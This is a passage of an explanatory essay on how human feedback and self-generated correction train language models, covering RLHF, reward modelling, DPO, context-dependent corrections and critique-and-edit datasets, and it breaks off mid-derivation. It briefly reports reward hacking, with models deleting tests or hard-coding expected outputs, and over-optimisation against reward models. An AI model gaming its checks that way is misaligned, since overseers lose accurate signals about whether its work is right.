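# Human feedback and self-generated correction in training AI systems

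## The claim and the training methods behind it

Developers train AI systems such as chat assistants in two broad phases. A system first learns from a very large body of text. A training procedure then changes the system using corrective signals, which are information about what was wrong with its outputs or what would have been better. These signals can come from people, automatic checks, other models or the system's own outputs. One claim is that people remain the most effective source of corrections that depend on context, even at the scale that modern training needs.

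The following invented example applies all four sources to one mistake. A receptionist at a clinic in Leeds asks an AI assistant for a short program that converts the dates in her appointment list to a standard format. The program turns 03/04/2026 into 4 March, but her clinic writes the day first, so the appointment is on 3 April.

The receptionist can correct this in a sentence, because she knows how her clinic writes dates. A unit test, which is a small program that runs another program on a fixed input and compares the result with an expected one, could correct it too. A test that expects 3 April will fail the assistant's program every time and takes very little computing to run, but somebody who knew the clinic's habit had to put "3 April" into it. A second model that is given the request and the program might flag that the date has two readings, and it might choose the right one if the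 request mentioned Leeds. Otherwise it has to guess. The assistant can also check its own work by rereading the program, or by writing it ten times and keeping the most common version. If most of the date-handling code in its training text puts the month first, the ten versions will probably agree on 4 March.

If the program also crashed on empty cells, that would be a fault at any clinic, and the test, the second model and the assistant could all find it without any facts about Leeds. The date error is a fault only because the receptionist works in Leeds, and the same program would have been right for a clinic in Ohio. A correction is context-dependent when whether it is right depends on facts about the situation or the person. The assistant's ten attempts are an example of self-generated correction, a signal that a model produces from its own outputs, judgements or confidence with no new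 outside information about the case. The unit test is an external check, a test outside the model that shows whether an output is right.

### What training changes in a language model

Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of his course on post-training, defines a language model as something that assigns probabilities to text. The model works on tokens, which are chunks of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

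P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

To write an answer, the system draws one token from this distribution, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions or even trillions of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers to make some texts more likely and others less likely, and training methods differ in how they pick those texts.

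Pre-training raises the probability of each next token in a huge collection of text written by people. It gives the model most of its knowledge and fluency but no habit of answering questions. The RLHF Book, Lambert's textbook, shows the effect with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pre-trained, named George W. Bush and then continued with fragments about Jeb Bush, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, gave the name, added his dates in office and stopped.

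That further training is called post-training. Its simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the next-token procedure of pre-training but uses prompts paired with good answers as the data. The model learns to reproduce those particular answers. The other methods use reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, something outside the training procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make answers with high rewards more likely and answers with low rewards less likely. Lambert's *Training Overview* gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random and, over many rounds of trial and error, learns to turn it on when the room is cold because doing so earns reward. With a language model, the prompt corresponds to the room's temperature, and the whole answer counts as a single action.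 A forty-line program with one bad line therefore gets a single reward, which doesn't identify the bad line.

Reinforcement learning can use any source of numerical scores. For mathematics and code, that source can be an external check. The appeal, as Calvin University's teaching notes *Training Pipeline* make clear, is that a test suite can grade every attempt with no person involved. The notes also list ways a model can earn the reward dishonestly, by deleting the tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. Many requests have no such test, so the score has to come from a person's judgement or a model's.

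### Demonstration, evaluation and correction

A person can contribute demonstrations, evaluations, or corrections to training. A demonstration doesn't depend on the system's own output, since the receptionist writes the program herself and the model learns to imitate it. An evaluation is a judgement on something the system did, such as a thumbs-down, a score, or a preference comparison, which picks the better of two outputs. A correction in the full sense names the fault or supplies the fix. An evaluation also becomes a corrective signal once training uses it, but it carries little information. A preference comparison holds at most one bit, and a thumbs-down on the receptionist's program contains nothing about dates. Lambert adds in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is often only the better of those offered, so both programs may be wrong.

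Evaluation nonetheless became the main form of human feedback, mostly because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but not demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body nothing like a human's. They asked people to compare pairs of clips instead of scoring each clip, because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing.

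The effect of a correction also depends on where it goes. If the receptionist types "we write the day first" into the conversation, her sentence becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next tokens, and the second program will very likely be right. But the model's parameters stay the same, so when a colleague opens a new conversation the next morning, the assistant is as likely as before to return 4 March, unless the product stores notes from old conversations and feeds them back in. Training changes the parameters, and so changes what every later user gets.

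*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) described a way to turn written feedback into training data. A person writes feedback on a model's first answer, and the model produces several revisions based on it. A scoring function picks the revision that best incorporates the feedback, and fine-tuning teaches the model to give that revision in response to the original request. The model has to be capable enough to act on the feedback. In a test where the feedback asked the model to remove offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest version 1%.

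The final training pair leaves out the feedback, which matters a good deal when a correction depends on context. The model learns to put the day first when it sees a request like the receptionist's. That is the right lesson if the request contains some sign that it comes from Leeds. Otherwise, training corrects the answer for Leeds but makes it wrong for Ohio, where the month comes first.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, step by step

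Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many human evaluations to change a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The contractors first wrote demonstrations, and supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts produced a model that could answer requests tolerably well, which was the starting point for RLHF proper.

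**Collecting comparisons.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking four answers gives 6 and ranking nine gives 36. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI customers, and the contractors had to infer from the text alone what each customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors could misread a customer's intention.

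**Fitting a reward model.** Forty people cannot score every answer a model produces in training, so the next step is to train a reward model on their judgements, which can then score any output. It is usually a language model whose last layer is replaced by one that outputs a single number. The training data, however, contain only choices between pairs of outputs, not scores.

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the link between the two from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose every answer has a hidden positive strength, and a judge picks A over B with probability strength(A) / (strength(A) + strength(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r, and dividing through by the numerator, gives

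P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log P(chosen over rejected) over all the comparisons.

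Suppose the receptionist's request mentions Leeds, program A puts the day first, program B puts the month first, and the untrained reward model scores them 0.2 and 1.0. The difference is −0.8, so the model gives A a probability of sigmoid(−0.8) = 0.31 of being preferred. A contractor chooses A, so the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. The gradient for each score has size 1 − 0.31 = 0.69, and training raises A's score and lowers B's. With a step size of 0.5, the scores move to about 0.55 and 0.66, and the probability of A rises to 0.47. A second step raises it to 0.60. If the model had already given A a probability of 0.95, the gradient would have had a size of only 0.05, so training concentrates on the comparisons that the model gets wrong. In a real network, each step changes shared parameters rather than two isolated scores, so the scores for other requests that mention British towns shift too.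 This is why a few tens of thousands of rankings can cover a much larger space of requests.

The same arithmetic shows a weakness when the request doesn't say where the clinic is. If half the contractors choose A and half choose B, the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal. The reward model then ends up with no preference on dates, even though each contractor may have been right about some clinic.

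People also make careless mistakes, even when one answer is much better. The formula doesn't account for this, because its chance of a wrong choice approaches zero as the gap between two answers grows, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of responses were random. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, each contractor would have picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of roughly 1.6.

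**Maximising the reward, with a penalty.** Reinforcement learning now adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well with the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels at all, since the reward model supplied every score. The quantity to maximise, on average over prompts and answers, is

r(answer) − β × log [ P_new(answer) / P_start(answer) ].

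The second term grows when the new model makes an answer far more likely than the starting model did. Averaged over answers, it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates people's judgement, and a model trained too far towards a high reward score ends up producing answers that score well but read badly. This failure is known as over-optimisation.

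The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the starting model relative to reward. The best compromise gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Suppose the starting model wrote the day-first program 20% of the time and the month-first program otherwise, and the reward model, after many comparisons, scores day-first 1.5 higher. With β = 1 the day-first share rises to 53%, with β = 0.5 to 83%, and with β = 0.1 to more than 99.9%. A large β preserves the starting model's habits even where people have clearly rejected them, while a small β makes the trained model follow the reward model closely, including its errors.

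The procedure can then be repeated with new comparisons of the improved model's answers. Christiano and colleagues showed why this helps when they tried collecting all the feedback at the start. In the video game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played endless rallies. The early clips had not taught the reward model enough about the situations a better player encounters.

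Ouyang and colleagues had contractors compare the finished models. The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and at equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had learned more than the individual preferences of the forty people who had. But these judges were also contractors, and no one asked customers whether the answers met their needs.

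### From the only source to one of several

RLHF began with robots and games. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. They used 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. People gave feedback on under 1% of what the agents did. Other researchers then applied the method to summarizing text, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied it to general requests. The release of ChatGPT at the end of that year made the method famous.

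Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, recalls that at this point human data was "the only viable way" to improve models by RLHF, because only people could write good enough answers or give reliable enough judgements. He says this stopped being true within a year or two, at about the time of GPT-4. Models began to write better answers than most human writers could supply in bulk, and to judge answers consistently enough that their judgements could replace human ones, a practice called AI feedback. Anthropic's work with a written list of principles was the earliest large documented case. The open recipe for Tülu 3 shows how far the mix of human and model data had shifted by late 2024. It used about a million instruction examples, mostly written by models, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Several recipes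 from 2026, including the one for Kimi K3, train a set of specialist models and use them to teach a single final model, so that much of the correction late in training comes from other models.

Companies still use human data. Lambert reports that academic studies find AI preference data about as good as human data, but that the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. He thinks people remain essential for establishing ground truth and for work at the edge of what models can do. He is well placed to know because he worked on Tülu 3, but companies do not publish their training recipes, and he says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Companies' spending on human data is some evidence that it works, though they may also keep buying it out of caution.

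### The claim as four premises

The claim that people remain the most effective source of context-dependent corrections, at the scale training needs, rests on four premises:

1. Some corrections depend on facts the model lacks.
2. People have those facts and can express them in a form training can use.
3. A model cannot produce an equivalent signal from its own outputs.
4. Human judgement is reliable and affordable enough at the scale required.

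The argument depends heavily on what "lacks" means in premise 1. A model may have learned that British clinics put the day first but have no information that this clinic is in Britain. Or the request may mention Leeds and the model may fail to use it. The correction needs a fact from outside only in the first case. In the second, another model, or a more careful check by the same one, could make the correction.

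Premise 2 can fail even when somebody has the facts, because that person may not be the one giving feedback. OpenAI's customers knew what they wanted from InstructGPT, but contractors who had never met them ranked its outputs. The form of the feedback can also lose the facts, since a comparison records that the rater preferred A to B but not why.

Premise 3 is hard to assess because it is unclear what counts as equivalent. The assistant cannot find out where the clinic is by rereading. But if a model gives the right answer only some of the time and can recognise it, its own judgement may be enough to make right answers more frequent. The premise therefore seems safe when the model lacks a fact but doubtful when it could already spot its mistake.

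The early figures on premise 4 were encouraging. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. The contractors compared clips of a second or two and answered in three to five seconds. Reading two long answers to a legal or medical question takes much longer and requires some knowledge of law or medicine.

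## Corrections that depend on context

Premise 1, that some corrections depend on facts the model lacks, is easy to accept, but it is harder to tell which corrections these are. Whether a correction is one of them depends largely on where the deciding fact was when the model answered.

### Where the deciding fact lies

The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to preference comparisons and suggests that many of them, perhaps most, ask for a non-basic judgement. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor, and the better answer to an etiquette question may depend on where the person lives. The paper gives this as one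 reason why raters agree on as few as 65% of comparisons in some datasets. Who could correct a non-basic judgement depends on which of four places holds the relevant fact.

The context that a correction depends on may be in the prompt. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer YES or NO. The model replies with a full sentence, and the user complains. The sentence would have been fine without the instruction, but anyone who reads the prompt has all the context needed to correct it. The correction can come from the user, another model, the same model on a second reading, or a short program that counts the words in the reply.

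The fact that a correction depends on may be something the model learned in pre-training. For example, a tourist asks how much to tip in a restaurant in Osaka, and the assistant suggests 20%, which would be right in Chicago. The model has almost certainly read that Japanese restaurants don't expect tips. A second model could catch the mistake, and the first might catch it if prompted to check local custom.

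A correction can depend on one person's wishes or circumstances. Suppose a woman asks a model for a speech for her brother's wedding, and the draft opens with a joke about his first marriage. The joke would go over very well at some weddings, but she knows that her brother still can't bear to hear about that marriage. Only she or someone else who knows the family can correct the draft.

A correction may also depend on an outcome that nobody has observed yet. Suppose a gardener in Dundee asks in May whether to plant out his tomatoes at the weekend, and the assistant says yes. On Tuesday a frost kills them. The gardener didn't know at the weekend that the frost was coming either, and on Tuesday a thermometer reading could provide the correction as well as he could.

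The receptionist's date error falls under general knowledge if her request mentions Leeds, and under her own circumstances if it doesn't.

### Why more computing cannot supply a missing fact

Call the deciding fact C. Suppose 1,000 clinics send the assistant the same request for a date program, word for word, with no clue to where they are. Half are British and half American, so C has two equally likely values. The model labels each request "day first" or "month first" by whatever method it likes, such as a single guess, a vote among fifty drafts or a long chain of reasoning. Because the requests are identical, no method can treat the British ones differently. If the model labels 70% of requests "day first", it will be right on about 350 of the 500 British clinics and 150 of the 500 American ones, which makes 500 out of 1,000. If q is the share it labels "day first", then

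P(right) = ½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½.

More computation can change q, but the result does not depend on q. By contrast, if a model has a 60% chance of answering an arithmetic question correctly on each attempt, the majority answer among 101 attempts is right about 98% of the time. More attempts help here because each one gives a little information about the answer, whereas the fifty drafts of the date program give none about the clinic.

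The general result behind this is the data-processing inequality. Let S be any signal computed from the model M, the prompt X and random numbers unconnected with C. Then

I(S; C) ≤ I(M, X; C),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is independent of the model and the prompt together, the right-hand side is zero, so S carries no information about C. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, extend this to repeated training. A model that generates its own training data and learns from it has, after any number of rounds, no more information about its target than it started with. The result holds for every training rule, provided that no outside data and no check against the truth enters the loop.

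Full independence is rare in practice. If 70% of the clinics that send this request are British, the best policy is to put the day first every time, which will be right 70% of the time. The maximum accuracy is always the probability of the most likely value of C, given all the information the model has. Self-generated correction can raise a model's accuracy to that maximum but not above it.

The inequality can seem to rule out learning that does happen. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength using only the rules and games against itself, yet by the classical measures it learned almost nothing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) rejects that conclusion as plainly wrong and traces it to an assumption in classical information theory that the observer has unlimited computing power. A real learner's computing power is limited, so working out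 what the rules imply creates information it can use. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) gives a similar account of how models improve without feedback, suggesting that they may contain "hidden knowledge" that is difficult to access.

The argument rests on C being independent of what the model has, so it doesn't show that self-training is useless. Enough computing can find good chess moves because the rules determine them, but nothing in the anonymous request determines how a clinic writes its dates. Methods that draw out existing knowledge have a corresponding limit. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), which trains models on problems they generate themselves, acknowledges that the method can only amplify what a model already knows and that the model's consistent errors still enter training.

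Pitis and colleagues ran an experiment that distinguishes errors caused by a missing fact from errors caused by a lack of ability. They had GPT-4 Turbo write a large set of comparisons in which changing the context reverses which answer is better. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An answer about nutrition and history suits a student in a nutrition class, and an answer about the economics suits a student entering a business competition. Without the context, the nine models they tested agreed with the labels 49% to 52% of the time, as expected when each answer is better in one of the two contexts. With a sentence on what the answer should contain, agreement rose to between 68% and 98.5%. The highest score came from a model that Pitis and colleagues had trained for the task, and people scored 97% on a sample of 100. The rise shows that even models from 2024 could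 often judge well once they had the context.

Pitis and colleagues also split a reward model's error into two parts. Let Δ be the amount by which one answer is better than another. Then

error in Δ ≤ (error when given the true context) + (change in the estimate when a guessed context replaces the true one).

Suppose the day-first program is better by 2.0 for the clinic in Leeds. A reward model given this location estimates the difference at 1.5, while one that wrongly guesses Ohio estimates it at −1.5. The second estimate is off by 3.5, of which 0.5 comes from imperfect judgement and 3.0 from the wrong guess. A better judge could remove the 0.5, but removing the 3.0 requires information about where the clinic is.

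### The poem experiment

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested a case that deliberately left out C. Their method labels examples without any outside answers by searching for the set of labels that a pre-trained model finds most coherent. To show where it fails, they imagined somebody who really likes poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, kept the pairs in which only one poem mentioned the word "sun", and always treated that poem as the preferred one. Llama 70B, which did the labelling, was told only to judge which poem was better, and its labels were no more accurate than random guessing.

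The same method had done well on truthfulness and school mathematics, so it wasn't simply broken. A model can judge poems coherently by metre or imagery and still miss a preference for the sun, just as fifty drafts can agree on a date format without showing which one the clinic uses. But Wen and colleagues designed the task to be impossible, and a score well above chance would have suggested a leak in the data. The experiment illustrates the information argument well but is weak evidence about real preferences, because real readers' tastes overlap and a model has read a great deal of what other readers think.

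A person doesn't have to judge every pair of poems. Given the sentence "I like poems that mention the sun", a word search could have labelled them all.

Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the preference not being salient to the model. Salience is how readily a model picks out a feature when the feature isn't specified, but low salience can cause trouble even when the prompt names the feature. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used statements from a fact-checking website that had separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, most of the methods tested still produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Because these methods failed to use information already in the prompt, it is not obvious that more information from a person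 would have helped.

### Inferring the fact or asking for it

An assistant often has more information than the current request. If it has the receptionist's earlier conversations, C is no longer independent of what it has been given. Pitis and colleagues tested how much a history helps. They wrote five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo make choices as each user would, and then asked it to infer the profile from some of those choices. Without a profile, their reward model predicted the user's other choices 53% of the time. A profile inferred from 2 choices raised this to 64%, 8 choices gave 70% and 32 gave 76%, close to the 80% it reached with the true profile.

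Other methods don't use a written profile. *UPSHIFT* (2026) measures how feedback shifted a model's internal representations in a user's past sessions and applies the average shift to new requests. With 40 simulated users, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's Elo rating on new topics from 1364 to 1605, which on the usual chess scale means winning about 80% of comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model on a simulated user's replies, and after 50 interactions its answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. When they reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, the model learned the new one.

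This is a good objection to the idea that a person must correct every answer. It is a weaker objection to premise 1, because the person supplied the information in the history, perhaps without meaning to. All three experiments also used simulated users, and real people are probably less consistent. And a history only helps with facts that persist. Last month's conversations may show that the clinic puts the day first in dates, but not that today's list came from an American supplier.

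The assistant could ask. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from the idea that a question is worth as much as its answer can improve the result. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the clinic is British. Asking raises the chance of a correct program from 90% to 100%, so it is worthwhile if a wrong program would be more than ten times as bad as the bother of answering. That is surely true for a list of medical appointments, but probably not for the colour of a chart.

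Models vary widely in how much they gain from asking the user questions. *LHAW* (2026) measured how often models succeeded at least once in three attempts at software tasks with missing details. GPT-5.2 scored 91% when it could ask the user, 22 points higher than when it couldn't. Sonnet 4.5 scored 79% and gained nothing from being able to ask, perhaps because it could already work out many of the missing details or because it asked the wrong questions.

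Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models often commit to one reading of an ambiguous request when they should ask for clarification. When prompted to ask, they either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to recover the missing fact. Confidence may be a poor guide to when a question is needed. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political value claims that have no settled answer, and the labelling methods they tested were about as confident on the claims as on the mathematics. The researchers caution that the mixture was unrealistic.

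Training can improve how models ask for clarification. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask about software tasks matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Asking more questions often made more work for the user without improving the results. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) narrows down a simulated user's stylistic preferences by having the user choose between a few candidate answers.

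Training on the receptionist's correction without her location makes the answer right for Leeds and wrong for Ohio. Training the assistant to ask which format the clinic uses is right for both, because the value of asking doesn't depend on C. But asking only helps if the person knows the answer, and the gardener could not have told the assistant about Tuesday's frost.

### Common wishes and written instructions

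A model trained on many people's judgements can predict fairly well what most people want. If 90% of users prefer short answers, a model that always gives short answers will please them without any information about individual users. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) says that the standard methods model a population's preferences well but have difficulty modelling differences between individuals.

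Average accuracy hides which users get the errors. If a model gives answers of the length that 90% of users want, its answers are the wrong length every time for the other 10%. In an experiment by Pitis and colleagues, a reward model with no information about the user agreed with one profile's choices 78% of the time and with another's only 31%, well below the 50% expected by chance. Self-generated correction wouldn't help a user with the second profile, since the model's own judgement conflicts with her preferences. Knowing what most people want therefore makes many personal corrections unnecessary, but people with unusual wishes still have to make the rest.

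I think the strongest objection to the case for constant human feedback comes from written instructions. A hospital group can write once that all its clinics put the day first in dates, and a model can apply that to a million appointment lists. Companies already steer assistants this way, with system prompts, written principles or rubrics. In Pitis and colleagues' experiment, a single profile applied to the whole test set raised average agreement from 53% to 80%.

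The reward model scored lower with profiles, which apply to many cases, than with more specific context. It reached 98.5% when each comparison came with its own criterion and 96% when each came with a description of the situation. The labels for the profiles came from a different procedure, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the order makes sense because a text that has to cover every case will leave more of each case unspecified.

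The writer also can't assume that a model will follow the text. Pitis and colleagues told models that they wanted bad examples and that poor answers should get higher ratings. On one dataset, the reward model UltraRM still agreed with the ordinary preferences 72% of the time, compared with 77% without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell to 39%, which is better but far from a full reversal. Newer models may well do better. Wen and colleagues, whose method removes human labels, still expect people to write the principles and check that a model interprets them as intended.

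### How often a person has to supply the fact

Premise 1 holds, but it covers fewer corrections than the phrase "context-dependent" suggests. A person doesn't have to supply a fact that is in the prompt or is general knowledge. The one-word answer and the tip in Osaka both depend on context, yet a model or a program could correct both. A model may need training or a better prompt to do so reliably.

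Some missing facts are about the world, and people aren't the only source of those. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a fixed computation can't produce information about an external mechanism from nothing, but that observation, intervention or independent verification can supply it. Reading a thermometer to check for frost is an observation, and planting a trial bed of tomatoes is an intervention. Somebody has to decide that the goal is for the tomatoes to survive, but that decision can remain in place for years while the thermometer provides a new correction every night.

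Some facts are personal or local but stable, such as a clinic's date format, a firm's house style or someone's liking for poems about the sun. A person has to supply such a fact once, and again only if it changes. They also have to do some checking that the model uses it.

The remaining facts arise with the case, and only a person has them. The woman writing the wedding speech could have mentioned her brother's divorce at the start if she had thought of it, but people often don't know what they want to rule out until they see it. *UPSHIFT* starts from the observation that preferences are often latent until a user responds to a first answer. Asking her in advance won't reveal a wish that the draft brings to mind, and her history may contain nothing about it, so a person has to respond each time. None of these studies measures how many real requests are like this, so premise 1 establishes that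 such corrections exist, but their share of the total is unknown.

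## What people supply when they correct a system

When the woman with the wedding speech reads the joke about her brother's first marriage, she can click thumbs-down, choose another draft or mark the line where the speech goes wrong. She can also write a sentence on why the joke has to go, replace it with a different opening, or finish the speech herself. Premise 2 is that people have the facts a correction needs and can express them in a form that training can use. She knows why the joke has to go, but a thumbs-down doesn't include the reason, and training can lose it even if she writes a full sentence about the divorce.

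### Thumbs and comparisons

Training on thumbs ratings makes answers that earned a thumbs-up more likely and answers that earned a thumbs-down less likely. A method called KTO does this without needing two answers to the same prompt. A click, like a comparison, carries at most one bit of information, and less if it is predictable. If 90% of clicks are thumbs-up, for example, the average click carries 0.47 bits. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a figure from a vendor's guide that only 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, and add that these users often hold extreme opinions.

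With a comparison it matters less how strict the rater is, because a harsh rater and a lenient one can both prefer B to A. Developers can skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs directly. It starts from the RLHF result that the best compromise makes each answer's probability proportional to P_start × e^(r/β). Solving for the reward gives

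r(answer) = β × log [ P_new(answer) / P_start(answer) ] + c,

where c is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Preferences depend only on differences in reward, so c cancels:

P(A over B) = sigmoid( β log [P_new(A) / P_start(A)] − β log [P_new(B) / P_start(B)] ).

Training uses this formula to fit the language model to people's recorded choices. Suppose the receptionist's assistant writes the day-first program 20% of the time and the month-first program 80%, and a contractor chooses day-first. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the formula gives 50%. If training moves the shares to 30% and 70%, the ratios become 1.5 and 0.875. With β = 1, the difference between their logarithms is ln 1.5 − ln 0.875 = 0.54, and the probability of the contractor's choice rises to 63%.

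Two drafts of the speech may differ in their opening, the length of their middle and the warmth of their ending, so the woman's choice between them doesn't reveal which difference she cared about. When many people share a wish, thousands of comparisons can separate the causes because the irrelevant differences average out, but nobody will make thousands of comparisons about her brother.

### Marking the first wrong step

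If one line of a forty-line program is wrong and every line is equally likely to be the wrong one, finding it takes log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits of information, or up to six yes-or-no judgements. Someone who can read the program can just point to the line.

In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, the machine-learning researcher circe describes a friend's paid work correcting a model's mathematical reasoning. The friend posed a question and supplied the final answer, and the model tried to reconstruct the reasoning. When it failed, he labelled the first wrong line and wrote a correct one. The model kept everything up to and including his line and tried again from there. It typically needed up to three or four corrections to produce a sound solution. This is a secondhand account of one worker's experience, but it shows why the first wrong line should be marked. Later lines may follow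 logically from the false step, and marking them wrong would teach the model to avoid good reasoning.

Developers can also use annotators' judgments of each step in a solution to train a reward model that scores steps instead of whole answers. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training with language feedback, reports that this works substantially better than scoring outcomes alone, because it penalizes the step that was wrong. But the method discards the annotator's reasons for judging a step wrong, and it is hard to apply where nobody can say whether an intermediate step is correct.

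If a model can work out the fix itself, people may only need to point out where the error is. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) started with 10,000 faulty solutions in which people had marked the errors. They simulated users who made remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error" without giving the fix. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote the solutions in response to these remarks and was then trained on the rewrites. Its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. This compares the model before and after training, so some of the gain may have come from the rewriting itself rather than from knowing where the errors were.

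### Written critiques and edits

A critique explains what is wrong but leaves someone else to fix it. An edit shows where the fault is and what should replace it, but may not make the reason clear. If a user deletes a joke, for example, a model could conclude that the user dislikes jokes in general.

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset for which NVIDIA collected both critiques and edits. The prompts came from people's conversations with ChatGPT, and a range of other models wrote two answers to each. Three to five annotators then wrote two to ten sentences on every answer, beginning with a set phrase about how helpful it was. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries took part. The dataset contains critiques of 81,642 answers, and a separate group of annotators edited 14,461 answers to address the critiques. Edits to code added 782 characters on average,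 probably comments and code for unusual cases, while edits to general answers added only 34.

Early on, editors often ignored the critique and changed what they thought needed changing. NVIDIA sent such tasks back for rework and kept the bad edits as negative examples. It also kept only the three critiques of each answer whose verdicts agreed most, because inspection showed that outliers tended to be mistakes. This filter is sensible for factual errors, but it could discard the right correction when a fault depends on context, for instance if four American annotators and one British annotator judged the receptionist's date program.

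NVIDIA trained one model to write critiques like the annotators' and another to edit answers in response. At first, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the critique identified a clear fault. This was probably because fine-tuning scores every token equally and human edits keep most of the original text. If an edit changes 4 tokens of a 400-token program, a model that copies the whole program gets 99% of the tokens right without making the correction. NVIDIA stopped the copying with a round of reinforcement learning, using a reward model that had learned to prefer good edits to both bad edits and unchanged copies.

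The critic and editor together raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 62.4 to 74.8 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests where a model judges the answers. A stronger Llama variant went from 85.0 to 87.0, with overlapping error margins. That variant scored 84.6 when it criticised and edited its own answers without the special training. An editor trained on the same edits but never given the critiques scored 84.5, while the matching editor that was given them scored 86.4. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of easier requests, the editor without critiques scored higher, at 67.4 against 64.4. Most of these gaps are small, but they suggest that critiques help more when it is less obvious what a better answer would look like.

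When the system is in use, the critic writes the critique without a person's help. Annotators taught it what people generally object to, and that skill transfers, but the critic has no access to facts about a new user.

Tayal and colleagues describe another way to use critiques, which is to keep them in the training text. The model then learns how to respond to an objection, and when a correction depends on context, the fact behind it stays with the example. According to the survey, the risk is that the model will obey any critique, including wrong ones.

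### Correcting the learner's own mistakes

Good demonstrations don't show how to recover from a mistake, however many of them a system is given. A driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane never shows what to do with two wheels on the verge. A system that imitates her will eventually drift there and have no example of how to get back.

Suppose a task has T steps and the learner errs with probability ε at each step as long as it is in situations the expert's examples cover. Suppose also that after its first mistake it is lost and gets every later step wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is then the sum, over all steps t from 1 to T, of the chance that a mistake has happened by step t:

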